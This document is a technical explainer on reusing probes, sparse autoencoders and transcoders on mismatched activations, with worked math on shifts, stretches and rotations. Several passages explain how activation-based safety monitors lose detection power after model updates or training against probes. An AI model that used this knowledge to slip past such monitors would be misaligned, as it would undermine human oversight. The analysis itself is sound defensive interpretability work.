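# Using probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders on activations they were not trained on

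## What do these tools do, and what do they assume about their input?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small models that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to find out what it represents and computes. A probe predicts one property of a piece of text, such as whether a request is harmful. The other two are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal state into a short list of parts that people can often name, and a transcoder does the same for one step of the model's computation. Researchers fit each tool to one location in one model, with one scaling of the activations and one body of text. Then they, or others who download the tool, use it under different conditions. The software usually runs without an error message, but the output may no longer mean what it did before.

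### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers (26 of them in Gemma 2 2B), and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions roughly like this:

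x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre of this token and of the earlier ones)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the residual stream, so a token's residual stream after layer 12 is the sum of its starting vector and the outputs of all attention and MLP steps up to that point.

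The equations leave out normalization. The model rescales a copy of the residual stream before passing it to the attention step, and does the same before the MLP. The residual stream itself stays unnormalized. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. After the division, every vector has a norm, or length, equal to the square root of its number of entries, which is 48 for a vector with 2,304 entries. Gemma 2 also normalizes the result of each attention and MLP step before adding it back to the residual stream, so its "MLP output" can mean the vector before or after that normalization.

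A hook point is the exact place in a model from which a researcher takes activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, uses three per layer: the outputs of the attention heads before the last linear map mixes them, the MLP output after its normalization, and the residual stream after the MLP. For transcoders, it uses a fourth, just after the normalization that precedes the MLP. The typical size of the numbers can differ between hook points by orders of magnitude, but the vectors often have the same number of entries, so a tool made for one hook point will often run on vectors from another.

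### Probes

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single number with a weight vector w and an offset b:

score = w·x + b

The probe flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, the score measures how far an activation lies along it, and the threshold is a point along that direction. Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts the score to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and picks the w and b that make −log p small on the positive examples and −log(1 − p) small on the negative ones.

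Probes can be trained on modest amounts of labelled data. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on at most 1,000 prompts each, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt as input. A common reason for keeping probes linear, given in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is that a nonlinear classifier may reach high accuracy with complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the model.

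That paper's probe also standardizes its input by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training activations. These values are part of the finished probe, like w and b, so anyone who moves the probe to another model has to decide what to do about them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs someone to have thought of the question and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis, which has a fair amount of evidence behind it, that much of a model's internal activity is approximately a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock. The SAE tries to learn the stock. It has an encoder and a decoder:

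f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector f(x) is much longer than x. In Gemma Scope it has between about 16,000 and 1 million entries, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Each entry corresponds to one latent, whose direction in the dictionary is one column of W_dec. The reconstruction starts from the vector b_dec and adds each latent's direction multiplied by its entry in f(x).

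Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on f(x) for not being sparse)

where λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy one will give up for a shorter list of active latents.

The function σ determines which latents are active, and the common choices are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero and is usually paired with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) explains that this penalty causes shrinkage. The SAE can lower its loss by making every strength slightly too small, so it underestimates strengths even on the activations it was trained on. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold θ for each latent, keeps values above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU with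 a penalty on the number of active latents.

The thresholds and biases in a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder are fixed in the units of the training activations, so the number of active latents can change when the scale of the input changes. A TopK encoder always selects K latents. BatchTopK, a hybrid, fixes only the average number over a training batch. According to *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used open-source library SAELens, the library saves BatchTopK SAEs in JumpReLU form. An SAE with "TopK" in its name may therefore use fixed thresholds.

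Activations may also be scaled during training. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a hook point by a constant C, chosen to make their mean squared norm 1, so that a good λ for one layer could be reused for the next. After training, they multiplied the thresholds and biases by C (with a small correction for centering) so that the published SAEs take raw activations. Normalizing the input first would therefore give these SAEs activations at the wrong scale.

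### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. Its input x is the input of an MLP, and its training loss compares its output TC(x) with what the MLP produces:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

An SAE describes a model's state, whereas the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues approximates the computation of an MLP layer, using more latents than the layer has neurons but activating only a few at once. Transcoders are useful for circuit analysis, the attempt to trace how a model gets from input to output. Individual MLP neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes tracing through them impractical. With transcoders, the direct effect of a latent in one layer on a latent in a later layer is the earlier latent's activation on the current token times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product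 is the same for every input, so one can read some of the connections between latents from the weights without running the model on any text.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduces skip transcoders, which add a linear shortcut, W_skip x, to the output so that the latents can mainly model what the MLP does beyond a linear map. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes skip transcoders trained for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Cross-layer transcoders imitate the MLPs of many layers jointly.

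SAEs and transcoders both assume that their input activations resemble the ones they were trained on. A transcoder also assumes that the MLP computes the same function as during training. If fine-tuning has changed the MLP's weights, the transcoder still imitates the original MLP.

### The measures

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Most SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have a target L0 between 10 and 150.

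Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations themselves:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean of x‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse than that. Published SAEs and transcoders score below 1 even on the kind of activations they were trained on. For instance, a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in *CLT-Forge* (2026) reached about 0.75 with an L0 of 22.5. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

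Papers use different formulas for this score, though. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the one above. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error x − x̂ in the numerator instead of its mean square. On native activations the two should nearly agree, since a trained SAE has little constant error left. For studying transfer, the first formula is safer because it includes constant error. If a borrowed SAE is wrong by the same vector on every token, the variance of the error is zero, and the second formula gives a perfect score of 1.

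Added loss measures the damage to the model. One runs the model on some text, swaps the activation at the hook point for its reconstruction (or the MLP's output for the transcoder's), lets the remaining layers carry on, and records how much the loss on predicting the next token goes up. An increase of 0.5 means that the model now gives the correct next token about 40% less probability, taking a geometric average. Many papers report "loss recovered" instead, which *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, defines as

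(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

with H_orig the normal loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_0 the loss when one replaces the activation by zeros. This can flatter an SAE. Say the normal loss is 2.5, the reconstruction brings it to 3.0 and zeros bring it to 12.5: the loss recovered is 95%, for a model that has become noticeably worse.

Explained variance and added loss do not have to move together. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was about the same. They conjecture that errors in the residual stream add more loss because all later layers depend on it, while one MLP's output is only a small part of the total. It therefore makes sense to compare a borrowed SAE with a native one at the same hook point. Neither metric measures whether the latents are useful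 for interpretation, so SAEBench treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but insufficient test.

Probes need other measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one:

AUROC = Pr[score(x⁺) > score(x⁻)]

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counted as half, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) specifies. Chance level is 0.5. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged.

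A deployed probe has a threshold, and its users are affected by its accuracy at that threshold, or more specifically by the share of harmful prompts it catches and the share of benign ones it flags by mistake. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. On a million benign prompts, that is an increase from about 10,000 false alarms to 151,000, which would be almost undetectable in a report that gave only AUROC.

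### What can differ between training and use

The settings for a SAELens training run are a decent checklist of what the finished SAE depends on. The user specifies a hook point (`hook_name`), a way of normalizing the activations (`normalize_activations`), a dataset and passage length (`dataset_path` and `context_size`), and a model (`model_name`). New activations can differ from the training activations in any of these four respects, and the same is true for probes and transcoders.

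The activations may come from a different place in the model than the ones the SAE was trained on. For example, the SAE may have been trained on the residual stream after layer 12 and the activations taken from layer 13, or from before the MLP instead of after it. Even at the right place, the scaling can differ, sometimes without the user choosing it. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that the default way of loading a model in TransformerLens, a popular library for this kind of work, processes the activations in a way that "may break your SAE". The text can also differ in language, subject or format, as when a tool trained on web pages is used on chat transcripts. Even single tokens can fall outside the training data. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, left out the markers for the beginning and end of a text when training their SAEs.

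Finally, the model can differ. Someone may have fine-tuned it, compressed it by storing its weights at lower precision, or switched to another model. Duan formalizes this case by asking whether a probe h, trained on the activations φ_M(x) of a model M, is still accurate on the activations φ_M′(x) of an updated model M′. Duan keeps the architecture and tokenizer fixed, so "layer 12" refers to the same position in both models. Unrelated models lack even this correspondence.

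In practice, these mismatches occur together. For example, if someone takes an SAE trained on a base model (one that has only been pretrained) and runs it on conversations with the chat version, both the model and the text have changed, so a bad result doesn't show which change caused it.

The software will rarely warn users that their activations differ from the ones a tool was trained on. SAELens describes its SAEs as working on any tensor with the correct input dimension, and the example on its front page passes random numbers to an SAE, which encodes them and returns latents. The library does store the hook point, model name and passage length with each SAE, but users have to check these themselves.

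### Why people reuse them anyway

Researchers apply existing SAEs to activations they were not trained on mostly because training a full new set takes so much storage and computing. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting all the sparsity variants, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes), which Google DeepMind (2024) likens to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Activations from a single hook point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up around 100 tebibytes. The project used more than a fifth of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters for the successor suite. Repeating this work for every fine-tuned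 version of Gemma that appears online is impractical.

Saving compute is a much weaker reason to reuse an existing tool when only one layer is needed. According to SAELens, training a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes hours on one A100, a common data-center GPU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 3 hours on a newer H200 for most single-layer transcoders, and about 140 H200-hours for five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B. A researcher who needs one layer of a small model could often just train a native tool.

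There are other reasons to borrow a tool. If the same dictionary works on two versions of a model, researchers can compare the versions latent by latent. McDougall and colleagues initialized their SAEs for instruction-tuned models from the base-model SAEs partly to keep such comparisons possible. Probes take little compute to train, so borrowing one mainly saves the expense of labeling data. People who run a probe as a safeguard may also have no choice about reusing it. Shire and Kim study a deployer whose underlying model changes on someone else's schedule while the probe and its threshold stay fixed.

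## What happens to a tool's output when activations shift, stretch or rotate?

Probes, SAEs and transcoders all begin by taking the dot product of an activation with a fixed vector and adding a fixed offset, once for a probe and thousands of times for an encoder. A shift adds the same vector to every activation. A stretch multiplies every activation by the same number. A rotation turns the whole set of activations without changing their lengths. Because the tools' first step is so simple, the effect of each change is easy to compute, and each affects the output differently. Real updates mix the three and affect some inputs more than others.

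### Shift: the order survives, the threshold doesn't

Suppose a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1 flags any activation that scores zero or more. A positive example at (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and a negative at (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. If an update adds d = (−1, 0.5) to every activation, every score changes by w·d = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so the positive drops to −0.5 and the negative to −3.5. All pairs keep their order, so the AUROC does not change. But any positive that used to score below 2.5 is now under the threshold, and if the positives all scored around 2, the probe catches none of them.

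The opposite shift, (1, −0.5), raises the negative example's score to 1.5, making it a false positive. A shift changes the score only through its component along w. The shift (1, 2) is twice as long as either of the other two but leaves the score unchanged, because w·d = 2 − 2 = 0.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a shift will usually be perpendicular to any given probe, but the small part along the probe can be enough to change its output. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral 7B on different datasets and measured how far the average benign prompt had moved at layer 12, in units of each entry's standard deviation. After 25 steps on general instructions, the shift was 29 units long and had a cosine of −0.001 with the probe's direction, so almost none of it was along the probe. After 25 steps on safety data, the shift was 51 units long with a cosine of 0.04, which is still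 nearly perpendicular but puts about 2 units along the probe.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) isolated the effect using constructed data with a known distortion. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged to machine precision, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney weakened the signal relative to the surrounding noise, AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. So a probe can fail at its threshold while its AUROC stays stable, and a drop in AUROC doesn't identify the cause.

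Shifts of this kind also occur in trained models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs in which the scores of harmful and benign completions both fell until the average harmful score was below the fixed boundary, although the two classes stayed separable. Shire and Kim saw a frozen threshold become much too lenient in only one case, an update from one version of Mistral 7B Instruct to the next. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

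The spread of the scores usually changes along with their average. Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises the mean by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above it, and the false alarm rate rises to 9%. If the update widens the spread by a quarter without changing the mean, the rate rises to 3%. If it does both, the rate rises to 14%.

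Shire and Kim tested how well changes in the mean and spread of benign scores explain changes in the false alarm rate. They looked at 120 combinations of update and layer in which the rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. Shifting and rescaling the old benign scores to match the new mean and spread reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of these cases. Shifting the scores without rescaling them did so in only 27%. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it cannot predict the change in advance.

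A shift multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the threshold is stricter. The same shift of one standard deviation raises the rate from 1% to about 9%, a ninefold rise, but from 5% to 26%, a fivefold rise. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the rate rose about 17-fold at a 1% target and 5-fold at 5%, averaged over random splits of the benign prompts.

For an SAE, the same calculation applies to each latent separately. A shift d changes the input to latent i by w_i·d, which varies between latents but is the same on every token. A latent whose encoder vector w_i points along the shift can become active on almost every token, and one that points against it can stop activating. Someone reading the latents might mistake the first for a feature of the new text or the new model, when its extra activity comes from the constant shift.

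### Stretch: fixed offsets and more active latents

Suppose a ReLU latent has an encoder bias of −3, and on some token the dot product of its encoder weights and the activation, w·x, is 2.8. The sum is −0.2, so the latent is off. Multiplying x by 1.25 raises w·x to 3.5 and the sum to 0.5, so the latent fires even though the activation's direction hasn't changed. This happens because the bias doesn't scale with the input.

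More generally, a JumpReLU latent with bias b and threshold θ fires when w·x > θ − b. After a stretch by a factor s, it fires when s(w·x) > θ − b, which is the same as

w·x > (θ − b) / s

with x the original activation. (A ReLU latent is the case θ = 0.) Stretching the input by 1.25 thus has the same effect on which latents fire as lowering every bar by a fifth, here from 3 to 2.4. Everything between the new bar and the old one now counts as active, so L0 goes up. If activations shrink, the bars rise and L0 goes down. This assumes that the bars are positive. A ReLU latent with a bias of +3 and w·x = −2.8 is on at 0.2 and switches off under the same stretch, so in principle L0 could fall. It rises when most of the latents near their bars have positive ones.

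Stretching also changes the latents' strengths, and not always in proportion. If w·x = 4, the ReLU latent above has strength 1. After the stretch its strength is 5 − 3 = 2, so it doubles when the input grows by only a quarter. A JumpReLU latent with no bias and a threshold of 3 scales in proportion if it was already on, going from 4 to 5 for the same input. But if the stretch pushes it over the threshold, its strength jumps from 0 to its full value, which is 3.5 in the example with w·x = 2.8. The decoder adds another error because its bias, b_dec, does not grow with the input. Even if every latent scaled perfectly, the reconstruction would be wrong by (s − 1)·b_dec on every token.

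A TopK SAE has no bar to clear, so its L0 is K before and after any stretch. That doesn't make it immune. Suppose K = 1 and two latents compete:

| | Before | After a stretch by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A: w·x = 4, bias −3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Latent B: w·x = 2, bias −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Selected | B | A |

The SAE now returns a different latent, but L0 is 1 in both columns, so the problem is visible only in the reconstruction or in which latents are active and how strongly. However, the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE saved in JumpReLU form does change with scale.

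Stretching every activation by the same factor s changes a probe's score from w·x + b to s(w·x) + b. The examples stay in the same order, and only those near the threshold cross it. For instance, a benign prompt with w·x = 0.9 and b = −1 scores −0.1 before a stretch by 1.25 and 0.125 after it. A stretch that differs between inputs is worse because it can also reorder the examples and so lower AUROC. If one prompt has w·x = 3 and another has w·x = 2, doubling only the second activation moves that prompt ahead of the first.

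Transcoders that take their input after RMSNorm, like those in Gemma Scope, are protected from uniform scaling of the residual stream, but not from shifts or rotations. If the whole stream grows by a quarter, the normalization cancels the growth and the transcoder gets the same input as before.

### A listed L0 of 68 and a count of about 105

The effect of scale on L0 came up in *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a question that ShayanShamsi posted on the download page of a Gemma Scope release. ShayanShamsi had taken an SAE for layer 20 of the base Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and a listed average L0 of 68, and run it on the instruction-tuned model. The first token of the prompt had 5,245 active latents, almost a third of the dictionary. The other 82 tokens had between 56 and 155, averaging about 105. If anything, these counts are slightly low, because the user's code only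 counted latents with a strength above 1, rather than above 0.

A member of Google's team answered that this was expected. Instruction-tuned models generally have larger activation norms, so more latents fire when one runs an SAE from the base model on them. This is the mechanism from the previous example, and a small stretch would be enough. With 16,384 latents, an average of 68 active means that a typical latent fires on about 0.4% of tokens, and an average of 105 means 0.64%. If the values of w·x follow a normal distribution around zero, stretching the activations by about 6% would raise the rate from 0.4% to 0.64%. With the fatter tail of an exponential distribution, it would take about 9%. These are rough estimates, but they make the explanation plausible for the 82 ordinary tokens.

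Lieberum and colleagues tested this more directly by rescaling the activations of the instruction-tuned 9B model so that their average norm matched the base model's. L0 fell, as expected from the explanation, but the SAEs did not improve. At a given L0, the unexplained variance was very slightly higher than without rescaling. The extra latents therefore seem to have helped the reconstruction somewhat, and a high L0 is weak evidence of damage on its own. Lieberum and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that SAEs tolerate a range of L0 values surprisingly well.

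We can't tell from the forum exchange how much of the increase came from fine-tuning, because the user's text also differed from the training text. The listed 68 is an average over text like that used in pretraining, while the user had a single 83-token prompt adapted from a coding tutorial. Running that prompt through the base model would have been the obvious control. The first token needs a separate explanation, because Gemma prompts normally start with a beginning-of-text marker that was left out of Gemma Scope's training data. There is therefore no reason to expect its SAEs to handle the marker well on either model. Including the first token raises the prompt's mean count from 105 to 167, which distorts the average.

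### Rotation: what matters is the direction the tool reads

A rotation keeps every length the same, but it can turn the difference between two classes away from the probe. Suppose the scores of harmful and benign prompts form two normal curves with the same spread, with their means d′ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

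AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses this to derive what a turn by an angle θ should cost. If the two classes are round clouds of equal size, projecting them onto the old direction shrinks the distance between their means by cos θ and leaves the spread as it was. The probe keeps a share cos θ of its separation.

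With d′ = 3, and with the benign cloud staying where it was so that the false alarm rate remains 1%, this gives:

| Angle | Separation kept | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.983 | 75% |
| 30° | 87% | 0.967 | 61% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.856 | 20% |
| 90° | 0% | 0.500 | 1% |

Rotating the activations by 30° barely changes the probe's AUROC, but the probe detects almost a fifth fewer harmful prompts. Past 90°, the separation is negative and the probe ranks harmful prompts below benign ones.

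In more than two dimensions, though, most rotations leave some directions alone. Let w = (1, 0, 0) and turn the second and third coordinates by 90°, so that (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1). The activation has moved noticeably, and its score is still 2. Writing the rotation as a matrix R makes the reason clear:

w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x

Rotating the activations has the same effect on a probe's scores as applying the opposite rotation to its weight vector w. If that opposite rotation barely changes w, the scores barely change, even if the activations rotate a lot in other dimensions. A probe can therefore still work well when the average similarity between old and new activations is low.

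An old probe can work as well as before even when the difference between the class means has rotated. Suppose that difference is (3, 0) in the old model and (3, 1.73) in the new one. It has turned by 30°, but its component along the old probe is still 3, and the probe separates the classes exactly as well as before. The classes now also differ along a second direction, which only a new probe could use. Something like this may explain Tsatsos's measurements on successors of four base models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by no more than 0.027, mostly upwards, on the main test set. Probes trained on the successors beat the original probe on its own model in all eight cases.

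The assumption of round clouds also matters a great deal. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. For a general probe w and a difference δ between the class means, the separation is

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

with Σ the covariance of the activations within a class. Keep δ = (3, 0) with a spread of 1 in the first coordinate, and tilt the probe by 30° to w = (0.87, 0.5). If the second coordinate has a spread of 0.1, the tilt is harmless: d′ stays at about 3 and AUROC at 0.983. If the second coordinate has a spread of 5, the tilted probe takes in a lot of irrelevant variation, d′ falls to about 1, and AUROC drops to 0.76. The angle is 30° both times.

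This is why the plain angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compared it with a version that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the transferred probe, v is a probe trained on the new data, and Σ is the covariance of the new data with both classes pooled. In each of eight settings, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in the transferred probes' AUROC, compared with between 6% and 72% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues moved probes between datasets and kept the model fixed, but the algebra is the same when the model changes. Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new setting, and the same examples can be used to measure AUROC directly. I would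 therefore use the weighted cosine more to explain why a probe transfers well or badly than to predict whether it will.

An SAE is more vulnerable to rotation than a probe because it has to reconstruct the whole activation, not just one component. A rotation in dimensions that a probe doesn't read leaves the probe unaffected but harms an SAE that has latents in those dimensions. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 4 along the direction of a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 3 and zero bias. If that vector rotates by 30°, the latent still fires, at 4·cos 30° = 3.46, but its decoder writes that amount along the old direction. The missing part has length 2, which is a quarter of the feature's squared length. Beyond about 41°, the dot product falls below 3 and the latent stops firing. Other latents whose directions are closer to the new one may reconstruct some of what is missing,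 in which case the reconstruction error understates how unreliable the latents' labels have become.

### Telling a misaligned tool from lost information

When a frozen probe does badly on new activations, the property it was trained to detect may still be there, in a direction the probe no longer matches. Or the model may have stopped representing it. The usual way to find out is to train a second probe on the new activations, with the same prompts and labels, and test both on the same held-out examples. If the refitted probe does as well as the original once did, the information survived and the frozen probe was misaligned. If the refitted probe is as bad as the frozen one, then at least a linear probe can no longer find the property. One can put a number on it:

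share recovered = (A_refitted − A_frozen) / (A_original − A_frozen)

where each A is a score such as AUROC. Duan calculated this for 42 combinations of probe and model update and found a median of 0.981, which suggests that those updates had mostly moved the information without destroying it.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), one training objective removed the information that its probes were meant to read. Even freshly trained probes lost accuracy, although the model's ability to predict text had not changed. In another experiment, probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the activations back to the old coordinates undid only about half of that drift. Undoing the rest required a map that also changes lengths and angles.

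Refitting a probe often recovers only part of the lost score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at the last checkpoint reached 0.792, recovering 52% of the loss. The paper warns against using this share to divide the loss into misalignment and lost information. A refitted probe can fall short because it had too few examples to find the new direction. It can also gain from new differences between the classes, as in Tsatsos's successor models, and so hide a real loss of information.

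The information may also have changed into a form that a linear probe can't read. In an image-classification experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a refitted linear probe identified the background of a photograph no better than chance, while a nonlinear probe could still identify it. A failed linear refit therefore shows at most that the information is no longer linearly readable.

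Another weakness of refitting is that it changes the probe as well as the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes under different instructions to the model. For one set of instructions, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on validation data of the kind they had been fitted to, in which the model was dealing with an ally. On trials with a rival, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The refitted probe had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in its training examples but not elsewhere. Someone who looked only at refitted probes would naturally have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. Both probes are therefore worth testing on data where the property and its likely proxies disagree.

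A simple intermediate step is to keep w and refit only the threshold. If this restores the probe, the activations had shifted or changed in spread, and no new labels for harmful examples are needed because benign prompts are enough to set a false alarm rate. This seems to describe most of Shire and Kim's cases. Retraining the whole probe typically changed its AUROC by less than 0.01, so a new direction offered almost no improvement even where the false alarm rate was far off target.

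The corresponding test for an SAE compares the frozen SAE with a native one on the same new activations. It takes much more compute, and it is fair only if both SAEs have the same L0. A stretch alone can raise the frozen SAE's L0, and an SAE with more active latents usually reconstructs better, so a comparison that ignores L0 can make a mismatched dictionary look nearly as good as a native one.

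## What goes wrong when the hook point or the normalization differs?

A user can load the right SAE and the right model and still get meaningless latents by taking activations from the wrong hook point or at the wrong scale. Encoding multiplies the activation by a matrix and compares the result with thresholds. The multiplication fails only if the vector has the wrong length, so SAELens accepts any tensor of the correct dimension.

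Checking the number of entries in an activation vector catches few hook-point mistakes. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 entries at every layer, and so do the inputs and outputs of every MLP. The concatenated output of the attention heads has only 2,048 (eight heads with 256 each), so running an attention SAE on the residual stream produces an error message. In GPT-2 small, an older model popular in interpretability research, the twelve heads have 64 entries each, for a total of 768. The residual stream also has 768, so the same mistake produces no error.

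The model's output can also look normal when the SAE reconstructs activations badly. SAELens has an option that adds the reconstruction error back after decoding, so the model continues with SAE(x) + (x − SAE(x)), which equals x. This is useful for studying small changes to the latents, but the model will write normal text however bad the SAE is. Circuit tracing with transcoders often adds back the error in the same way. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models after replacing each MLP with a transcoder plus an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. They report that their replacement models agreed with the originals on the most likely next token for 97% to 99% of prompts. Such a figure is evidence of the transcoders' accuracy only if the test leaves out the error terms.

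### Which vector is the output of layer 12?

In TransformerLens, `blocks.12.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream before layer 12 and `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` is the stream after it, so they are one layer apart despite sharing a number. The vector at `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` is also available as `blocks.13.hook_resid_pre`. Gemma Scope numbers layers from zero, so its layer 12 is the thirteenth.

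Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, can return a list called `hidden_states`, whose entry 0 holds the token embeddings that enter the first layer. The output of layer L is therefore `hidden_states[L + 1]`. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, states this rule for users of a set of SAEs. Anyone who uses `hidden_states[12]` with a layer-12 SAE gets the output of layer 11.

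The rule may not hold at the last layer. dams2005 applies it to layer 31, the model's last, and trained the SAE on that layer's direct output. But the model normalizes the stream once more before predicting a token. If the library stores the last entry of `hidden_states` after this final normalization, that entry is not the output of layer 31, and the SAE gets vectors with a different scale and different proportions between the entries. L0 wouldn't help detect the problem, because this is a TopK SAE, which fixes L0 at K = 128. dams2005 checked that the exported weights matched the originals, that encoding and decoding ran, and that 256 real layer-31 vectors gave finite reconstructions. These checks can all pass even if users later supply the wrong vectors. Taking the activations with a hook on the layer itself avoids the problem.

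Names like "attention output" and "MLP output" are also ambiguous. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the heads' outputs before the matrix W_O mixes them. W_O changes the coordinates, so the SAE's directions have no meaning for the mixed output, even in a model where both vectors have the same number of entries. Their MLP SAEs use the MLP output after Gemma 2's extra normalization. If the code implements the MLP and this normalization as separate modules, a hook on the MLP returns the vector before normalization. No single scale factor can convert one version to the other, because the normalization divides by a number that varies between tokens and multiplies by a gain that varies between entries.

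The Qwen-3 transcoders that Mao and colleagues used, like Gemma Scope's, take their input after the normalization that precedes the MLP. If someone passes them the residual stream instead, the input vectors have whatever norm the stream has at that layer.

### How different are neighboring layers?

Being off by one layer in the residual stream is usually less serious, because each layer adds to the stream without replacing it. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the average angle between the residual streams at every pair of layers in three Pythia models, a family of small open models. They left out the last layer, which had a distinct pattern of reconstruction errors and which they thought needed its own SAE. Their results imply that the closest two layers, which are neighbors in each model, are about 34° apart in Pythia 160M, 28° in Pythia 410M and 25° in Pythia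 1B. The most distant layers are 81° to 86° apart, almost perpendicular.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) also found that adjacent layers are more alike in larger models. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring for people who work with today's much larger models, though neither study tested models of that size.

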